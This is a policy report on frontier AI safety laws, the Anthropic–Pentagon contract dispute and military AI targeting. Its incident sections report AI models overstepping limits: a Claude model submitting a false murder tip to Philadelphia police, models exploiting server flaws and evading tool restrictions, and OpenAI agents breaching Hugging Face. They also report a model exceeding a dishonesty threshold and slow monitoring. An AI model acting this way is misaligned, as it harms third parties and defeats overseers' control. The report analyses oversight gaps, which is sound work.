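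The fines are small compared with a large developer's revenue. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, that California's $1 million fine does little to deter a company such as Anthropic, whose yearly revenue was then approaching $20 billion. At that rate, Anthropic would take in $1 million in about 26 minutes. New York's $3 million fine would take 79 minutes, and the EU's fine of 3% of yearly revenue would take about 11 days. In California and New York, these fines apply only to large developers. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report incidents, but neither law sets a fine for failing to do so.

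Legislators in California and New York had considered tougher versions of their laws. Late changes to SB 53 cut the maximum fine from $10 million and removed risk assessments of internal models from the public disclosures, according to the California Legislature's analysis. A California State Assembly committee had wanted yearly outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not require them. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that New York also dropped its audit requirement.

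### What employees can safely report

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. To be protected, they need reasonable cause to believe that the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that it has broken the law. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

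Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to each person who makes one. This improves on Anthropic's policy, which sets no deadline for an answer, though a company could send the same "still investigating" message every month.

The section does not cover disclosures to journalists or outside researchers, so SB 53 may not protect everything the three former OpenAI employees did, even if they are right about why the company dismissed them. California's late changes also removed protection for contractors, whom the EU directive covers. Staff in New York must rely on the state's general employment law.

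### A duty the company can rewrite

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. If the framework forbids releasing any model that scores above 50 on a test of dangerous ability, releasing one that scores 60 would break the law. But if the company first raises the limit to 70, the release would comply with the framework. The company must publish the change and a justification within 30 days, so the public may not see the explanation until weeks after the model comes out.

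The law also gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week later the company released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit did not apply. SB 53 was not yet in force. If it had been, the attorney general would have had a clear case against xAI because its limit was exact, while a company that had only promised to "consider" delaying a dishonest model would have faced little legal risk.

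Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher calls it significantly thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. By that account, Anthropic's legal duties therefore stayed the same when it dropped its promise to pause two months later. OpenAI also has a separate document for its legal duties.

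A company can have a legitimate reason to keep two documents. If it risks a fine for every broken promise, it will promise less, and ambitious voluntary goals may be better than none. But the document a company advertises may not be the one the law enforces.

Some provisions make it harder to weaken a framework:

- **Required topics.** An American framework has to cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, outside assessments and the risks of internal use. California asks only how a company "approaches" them, so a company could comply by explaining that it seldom uses outside assessors. New York asks for a detailed account of how it "handles" them.
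- **False statements.** Both states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. This applies to voluntary documents too, but it excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic could probably use that defence for its August claim that AI had "not yet" doubled the speed of its research, since the claim matched its central estimate.
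- **New rules.** A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, paid for by the developers, can add reporting and publication requirements. The Act does not clearly let it decide how dangerous a model may be.
- **Measurable thresholds.** Under the EU Code, as *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes it, a company's risk tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The company still chooses where to put them.

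The AI Act provides the strongest check because it requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks whatever their frameworks contain. The European Commission can therefore find a framework inadequate even if the company followed it exactly, while California's attorney general has no comparable standard to apply.

Gallagher notes that the policy analyst Dean Ball sees SB 53's lack of detailed rules as arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for officials to know the best standards. She agrees that politicians should not write the standards, but objects that the companies now write them. She suggests using the model from accounting, where an independent board writes the rules and a federal regulator supervises the board. That would fix the main fault in the American laws, provided the board could hire enough people who understand the AI models and do not expect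 to work for the companies afterward.

### Complaints without a ruling

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cybersecurity. Its Preparedness Framework links that rating to safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour. According to Gallagher, OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI argued that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that could also act alone over long periods. It also said it had no robust way to test for that ability. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that the wording was clear.

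Google faced a different complaint the same month. It released an upgraded "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, and pointed to its evaluations of that older model. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new model card, which led the Midas Project to suspect that the upgraded Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If so, Google may have published its report a week late under SB 53. Google said it had run more tests and found the upgrade safe to launch.

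No regulator appears to have ruled publicly on either complaint. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and New York's Act also gives private citizens no right to sue. An outsider can therefore report a suspected breach but cannot force a ruling on it.

The state laws may not last. Gallagher reports that in March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws, without proposing a federal requirement for safety frameworks. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

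### A false murder tip in Philadelphia

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published a report that shows how little the incident rules cover. In Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company described four kinds of unintended behaviour by Claude models during tests and internal use:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites
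- getting round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

In the best-known case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the site gave no description of a perpetrator. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) says that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had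 not forbidden it to submit forms.

Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip was submitted, and Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had not known about it until then. The police found that the site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to them. They called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

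It is unclear how much of the 81 days passed before Anthropic noticed the tip. In another case, the company took about seven months to detect an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four intrusions into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search did not cover all the relevant ones. In August, collecting material for an outside review by METR led the company to the missing transcripts, which revealed a January intrusion by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

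No deadline in the three laws would have forced Anthropic to tell the police sooner. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident has to involve one of the following:

- death or injury after someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- death or injury after a developer loses control of a model
- a model that deceives its developer to defeat controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

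A false tip is none of these, and would not have been even if it had led police to arrest an innocent person. Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, also may not have been trained with enough computing power to count as a frontier model. New York's 72-hour rule uses the same definition and is not yet in force. The EU Code's deadlines apply to serious harm, such as a death or a major cyberattack.

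Even the breach of Hugging Face may not have counted as a reportable incident in California. Nobody was hurt, and OpenAI could argue that its agents exploited software flaws without deceiving the company. The EU Code, by contrast, gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If OpenAI did report the breach to California, the public might not know, because these reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The state's first yearly summary of the reports, with the companies' names removed, is not due until 2027.

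The deadlines also start only when a developer learns of an incident. A company that searches 481 million transcripts may therefore have more incidents to explain than one that barely looks. A better rule would require developers to monitor tests that might reach the internet and to tell any affected organisation promptly, even when nobody has been hurt.

### The lawsuit over Hugging Face

Because private citizens cannot enforce SB 53, the main lawsuit over the breach relies on older law. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, and the law firm Gerstein Harrow sued OpenAI in San Francisco in late September. The suit asks the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). This appears to be the case that Duball called a class action, although *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following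 Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) describes it simply as a suit by a public interest law group.

The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's computers without permission. They also cite a state law, in force since January, that bars developers from defending themselves by arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

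The hardest part to prove may be that OpenAI acted "knowingly". Removing one defence does not show that anyone at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing. The plaintiffs could point to the security alert of 27 June and the earlier warnings from employees. OpenAI could answer that knowing about weak monitoring is different from knowing about a break-in.

### Europe and the research exemption

The EU can impose much larger penalties, but it may not be able to do so here. By October its AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked other companies, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal proceedings over the attacks on Hugging Face and three other firms could begin in December. Early that month,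 the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies to its questions.

Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover these incidents. As adopted in 2024, it excludes research, testing and development work on a model before it goes on the market. The exemption fits OpenAI's unreleased research model fairly well. It also fits the January intrusion, which involved a version of Opus 4.6 that was not yet on sale.

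The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. The agents reached real servers, but the companies can argue that they meant their tests to stay inside a laboratory or simulation. The wording gives that argument some support, although it would be odd if a developer escaped the law because its containment had failed. The argument would be much weaker for Haiku 4.5, which had been on sale for nine months when it sent the false tip.

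Timing is another obstacle, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July and the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August. If the companies win on the research exemption, the EU will have little control over a model when its developer knows least about it. California's law at least requires large developers to explain how they manage the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades their oversight.

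## Anthropic and the Pentagon: limits on use under military pressure

California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, so a company that wants to limit how the US military uses its model has to put the limits in the contract. Anthropic had two such limits. In early 2026 it refused to remove them, and the Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security.

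### The contract and the demand

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using a special version called Claude Gov in March 2025. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

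Anthropic's military terms were looser than its ordinary ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets with no human involved. The Pentagon granted the clearance with both bans in place.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

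Anthropic's wording could forbid legal uses, while Hegseth's would let the military do anything the law allowed at the time of use. If Congress loosened the law on surveillance, Hegseth's wording would permit more uses without a new negotiation.

### Two reasonable positions

The Pentagon's main argument was that the government, not Anthropic, should decide how the military uses AI. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) also argues that a military cannot plan properly if a supplier of essential software reserves control over lawful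 uses.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, treated this as an offer of flexibility. It was, but no commander would want to have to call a supplier for permission during an attack.

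Amodei had a different reason for each ban. Reason's *AI Companies Learn the Word No* quotes him as saying that today's systems are "not reliable enough" to choose and attack targets without human involvement. This is a claim about what the systems can do, so tests could support or refute it. It would be easier to defend with a published error rate and a stated level of reliability at which Anthropic would lift the ban.

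His reason for the surveillance ban would apply even if the model were perfectly reliable. AI can combine commercially available data into a detailed picture of each person's life, across a whole population. Anthropic argued that existing law was not written with this ability in mind. A promise to obey the law gives little protection against a practice the law does not yet adequately cover. The Pentagon could fairly answer that Congress should change the law, but a supplier does not have to help with the surveillance in the meantime.

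### The deadline and the blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, the day Anthropic revised its safety policy to remove its promise to pause. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the bans. These threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that the company was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential.

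Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline had passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave some of them six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Read literally, this barred military contractors from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

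The Pentagon wrote its justification afterwards. Its regulations called for the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael, the negotiator, wrote it. His four-page memo is dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two courts

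Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the difference between them explains most of what followed. The first, passed in 2010, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, read it to cover the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. Only that court can review designations under the 2018 law, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

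| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, San Francisco | Temporarily blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under the 2010 law |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while the case continued |
| 27 August | Federal district court, San Francisco | Ruled those three measures unlawful and granted a permanent injunction |
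| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one |

In August Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no fair chance to respond. She also ruled that the government had misused the 2010 law, which deals with covert sabotage, not open disagreement over a contract. She said the Pentagon could choose another supplier. The government had conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all dealings with Anthropic.

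The factual case for the designation had weakened by then. Michael had first told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not reach, change or disable a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and Michael dropped the claim in his next declaration, a week later. The government then relied on the risk that a future version might contain hidden faults. But the Pentagon tests each new version before using it, and the government produced no evidence that those tests were inadequate.

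Fortune (2026) reports that government lawyers told a July hearing that AI models were "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department could not evaluate them as it needed to. This argument has some merit, because clean test results are poor evidence about rare or hidden behaviour. But it applies equally to every other developer's models, and the government accepted that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than the rest, so the remaining issue was whether the Pentagon trusted the company.

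The D.C. Circuit thought that was enough under the 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot keep using an old version for ever. The judges also accepted that Hegseth could make a clean break instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude.

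Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" means something deceptive, because it appears in a list with words such as "sabotage". Her reading seems better. All developers shape their models through training, so under the majority's reading the Pentagon could threaten almost any AI supplier whose restrictions it disliked.

The courts also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. Lin found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic's speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted because the company rejected an essential contract term. The timing does not settle this, because Amodei refused the term and publicly criticised it in the same statement. Hegseth had threatened the designation two days earlier, which supports the D.C. Circuit's finding, but the dispute was already in the press by then. Michael's memo is better evidence for Lin's view,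 because it lists Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown.

Neither case is over. The government appealed the March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) said an appeal of the August ruling was also expected. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the September ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) said in late November that they would probably agree to rehear it, since the full court had reversed three major panel rulings favouring the executive since 2018.

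### What the refusal cost

The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.5% of Anthropic's revenue in early 2026. The company could have given that up fairly easily, but losing the Pentagon's contractors as customers was a greater danger.

Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. In the California case, however, Anthropic only forecast that, if all the measures took effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Lin blocked the broadest measures within a month, so the actual loss is probably much smaller.

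Some of the damage was immediate. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. The designation under the 2018 law has stayed in force throughout. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in September the designation still allowed the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of contractors' defence work.

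Parts of the federal government still worked with Anthropic after its refusal. By mid-April, according to news reports cited in the California case, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying the company's Mythos model. Anthropic signed the White House accord four days after losing in the D.C. Circuit. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, describes the administration as not entirely aligned on the company.

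The government cited Anthropic's growing revenue as evidence that the company had suffered little harm. Lin largely discounted this because the growth came after her injunction. But Anthropic could not have counted on an injunction when it refused. It kept its promise knowing that the Pentagon was threatening far more than one contract, which is strong evidence of commitment.

### What rivals accepted

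Hegseth's January order applied to all suppliers, so any new AI contract with OpenAI, Google or xAI had to allow "any lawful use" to comply with it. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". He had just lost a customer and was criticising the rival that had stepped in, so his opinion is weak evidence about OpenAI's safeguards. But it raises the question of whether software can substitute for a contractual ban. The table broadly compares the three approaches.

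| | Named bans | "Any lawful use" | A technical safety layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it rules out | The listed uses, even if they are legal | Only what the law forbids | Requests that the software recognises as forbidden |
| Who can change it | The two parties, by agreement | Lawmakers and courts | Whoever controls the software |
| What an outsider needs to find a breach | Records of actual use | Records of actual use, and an answer to any disputed legal question | Records of what it blocked, and tests of what it misses |

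A safety layer might detect a request to select a target. Mass surveillance is harder to catch, because each request can look harmless. An analyst may have good reason to ask for a summary of one person's travel and purchases. The same request repeated for ten million people is mass surveillance, but software that checks each request separately would miss it.

Some employees of OpenAI and Google did not share their employers' willingness to deal with the Pentagon and filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, according to the court record in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Their employers now have less room to bargain. Henderson warned that any company that replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

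### Could anyone check a usage limit?

Anthropic's two bans were written terms that the company could not enforce through the software, and it could not see the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the scoring system cannot block anything. This lack of access helped Anthropic in California, because it meant the company could not sabotage the model mid-operation. It also meant that Anthropic had no direct way of knowing whether the Pentagon was respecting the bans.

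Anthropic could still ask how its technology had been used. According to media reports that it submitted to the D.C. Circuit, the company raised concerns with Palantir, a defence contractor, about the role of Anthropic's technology in the 3 January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the Pentagon had misunderstood the exchange, and Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use. Michael nevertheless cited the questions in his memo as a reason to distrust Anthropic. Other suppliers will have noticed that asking how the military used their products can count against them.

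If Anthropic had discovered a breach, it could have sued or declined to supply the next version. To win in court, it would have needed evidence, much of it probably classified, and it would have had to show what the terms meant. "Mass" surveillance has no obvious minimum number of people, and a weapon might count as supervised even if one tired operator approves a target every few seconds.

A better checker would have a security clearance and work for neither the supplier nor the unit using the model. Congress could give the job to one of its own committees or to an inspector general, the official who investigates a department from within. The inspector could start with the existing risk scores and then read a sample of prompts.

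Sampling alone would probably miss a small secret programme, just as a few thousand safety tests can miss a rare failure. If one prompt in 100,000 belonged to a forbidden use, an inspector would need to read about 300,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing one. The inspector could more efficiently ask for a list of every system connected to the model, with each system's purpose and the data it receives. A mass surveillance programme needs a large supply of personal data, which is harder to hide than a few prompts.

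Without such an inspector, the public cannot tell whether the Pentagon followed the bans while using Claude, including during the war with Iran. "Any lawful use" has the same weakness, since nobody can confirm that a secret use was lawful without knowing what it was.

### Asking companies to predict their own risks

The Pentagon has also turned to AI companies for warnings about their products. Contracts quoted by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, provided for "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises". The companies were to help the department understand the dangers of the next generation of models so it could avoid "strategic surprise".

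Developers are an obvious source for such forecasts because they see new models before anyone else. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that relying on developers is a conflict of interest and that independent assessment would serve the public better. She also questioned the developers' competence, because models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' networks during tests.

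A company that predicts serious trouble with its next model gives the Pentagon a reason not to buy that model, while predicting trouble from a foreign competitor's model may win the company more work. The Pentagon would struggle to correct for this bias if its lawyers are right about how hard the models are to evaluate.

The contracts could still produce something useful if they required suppliers to make forecasts that the department could score. A company might forecast a 5% chance that its next model will get past the Pentagon's monitoring within six months of delivery. If the model did get past, that alone would not prove the forecast wrong, but after several dozen forecasts from each supplier, the department would know which suppliers habitually understated the danger.

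## The US military's rules for AI weapons and targeting

Once a supplier accepts "any lawful use", the main limits on what the US military does with AI are the law and the Pentagon's own rules. Many of those rules are public. They cover how much control people should keep over weapons, how the military should test them and who must approve them, but they deal mainly with weapons that choose their own targets. When the United States attacked Iran in February 2026, its forces relied heavily on AI to help people choose targets. On the first day, missiles hit a primary school in Minab.

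### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons dates from 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which could mean approving every target or only deciding where and when to switch the weapon on. The policy doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made the same point about the earlier version.

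The military has to test these weapons in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get input from the operator. After a software change, testers check that critical safety features still work.

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before troops can use them. This review isn't required for weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected, or for supervised systems that defend bases, ships or drones against incoming missiles and other equipment. The deputy secretary can waive the review for "urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023) counts this waiver among the policy's significant loopholes.

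Outsiders can't easily find out whether the review has ever stopped a weapon. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet needed the review. Breaking Defense (2023) inferred that either nobody had proposed a weapon that met the criteria or someone had waived the review. It was still unclear in 2023 whether any weapon had gone through it.

| Subject | What the directive makes public | What it leaves out |
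|---|---|---|
| Human control | Operators must be able to exercise "appropriate" judgement | How much judgement a particular weapon allows |
| Mistakes | The military must reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" | What rate is acceptable |
| Testing | Tests must be realistic and allow for enemy countermeasures | The results, which the military often classifies |
| Approval | Three senior officials must approve certain weapons twice | Which weapons they approved, rejected or exempted |

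The Pentagon has a stronger case for keeping detailed test results secret than for withholding the rate of mistaken attacks it considers acceptable, because that rate would reveal much less to an enemy. The directive makes an under secretary responsible for setting minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, so such figures may exist. But unless the Pentagon publishes them, nobody outside it can show that a weapon fails to meet them.

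Outsiders also have no formal part in the review. The working group that advises the three officials consists entirely of federal employees and serving members of the armed forces. The scope of the rules is open to argument too, because no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026).

### Rules for software that recommends targets

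The directive applies only to weapons, so a program that recommends targets to a human planner seems to fall outside it, even if the planner accepts nearly every recommendation.

Broader policies do cover such programs. In February 2020 the Department of Defense adopted five principles for its AI:

- **Responsible:** staff use appropriate judgement and remain answerable for what the AI does.
- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
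- **Traceable:** the relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its methods and data sources.
- **Reliable:** each system has well-defined uses, and the department tests it for those uses throughout its life.
- **Governable:** people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

These aims are sensible, but none specifies what would count as meeting it. The Pentagon's 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm was more practical. According to the legal publication Lawfare, the Pentagon released the plan in August, then issued a formal policy, hired about 166 people and set up internal bodies to carry it out. The plan included instructions to use AI to reduce the risk of harm. It was partly meant to make the military more effective, since hitting the wrong building does not help defeat the enemy.

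### Fewer people to check

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to judge independently whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Under the directive, the office oversees testing standards for autonomous weapons and decides whether the weapons it oversees have met them. In May 2025 Hegseth signed a memo cutting its staff by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive. He argued that the office did redundant work that was not required by law and slowed the delivery of weapons. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

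Some of the work may well have been redundant, because the armed services also test their own weapons. But the services usually want the weapons they test, and a smaller central office has to rely more on their results, much as the FAA relied on Boeing's employees.

The Pentagon also cut the staff who worked on preventing civilian harm. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that an unreleased Pentagon review named those cuts as one of the causes of the Minab strike.

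Meanwhile, Hegseth was pushing the military to adopt AI faster. In January 2026 he promised an "AI-first" strategy, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). In September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

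The department's best argument for speed is that soldiers may die in drone attacks while officials review a weapon that could have protected them. A spokesperson for its counter-drone task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat", according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*. However, the directive already exempts many supervised defences against drones from senior review, so the argument does little to justify weaker checks on weapons and software used to attack.

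### How Maven speeds up targeting

The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps planners pick targets and weapons. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on it to identify the most important targets. Planners click, drag and drop to prepare a strike, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. With Maven's help, the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and 13,000 within a month.

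A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Each target may have been reviewed for much longer than that, because planners can prepare a list before a war and many people can work on it at once. If a proper check takes an analyst 20 minutes, 14 analysts working around the clock could check a thousand targets in a day. A military that finds targets faster can still check them, but it needs more people to do so. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence, and that mistakes will follow.

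Maven also identifies objects less accurately than human analysts, according to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times. It was correct about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The system may have improved since then. These figures measure whether Maven can recognise an object in an image. The reported problem at Minab was instead that the building, which was where the target database placed it, had become a school.

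### What is established about Minab

On the morning of 28 February, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school and a neighbouring pharmacy. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. O'Connor gives 156 dead, including 120 children, and some other counts are higher.

The school stood beside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that the attackers had used accurate guided weapons, not stray ones. Just Security reports that video shows an American-made Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the compound the same day, and that experts found the missile fragments were consistent with a Tomahawk. The United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. The Washington Post (2026) reported that Israel says it had no role in the strike.

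The public evidence strongly suggests that the United States carried out the attack. On 7 March, however, President Trump blamed Iran without offering evidence, according to ProPublica. By June the US government had not formally admitted harming civilians, though it had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the compound.

### Why the missiles hit a school

The cause is unsettled, and nearly all the evidence about it comes from people who spoke anonymously. The explanation they most agree on is outdated intelligence. In March, news organisations reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States at fault and that old targeting data might be the reason.

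The Decoder, citing the LA Times, reports that an analyst flagged the change in 2019, but in a tool that wasn't connected to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database, and the images they used were seven years old. Semafor adds that newer satellite images showed extra walls and a separate entrance, but a reviewer who had only the old information had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

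According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three people told CNN that the Pentagon's targeting software contained alerts about old intelligence, and that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to verify it again. If they are right, part of the checking system worked and people overrode it, as OpenAI's staff did when they let a test continue after a security alert.

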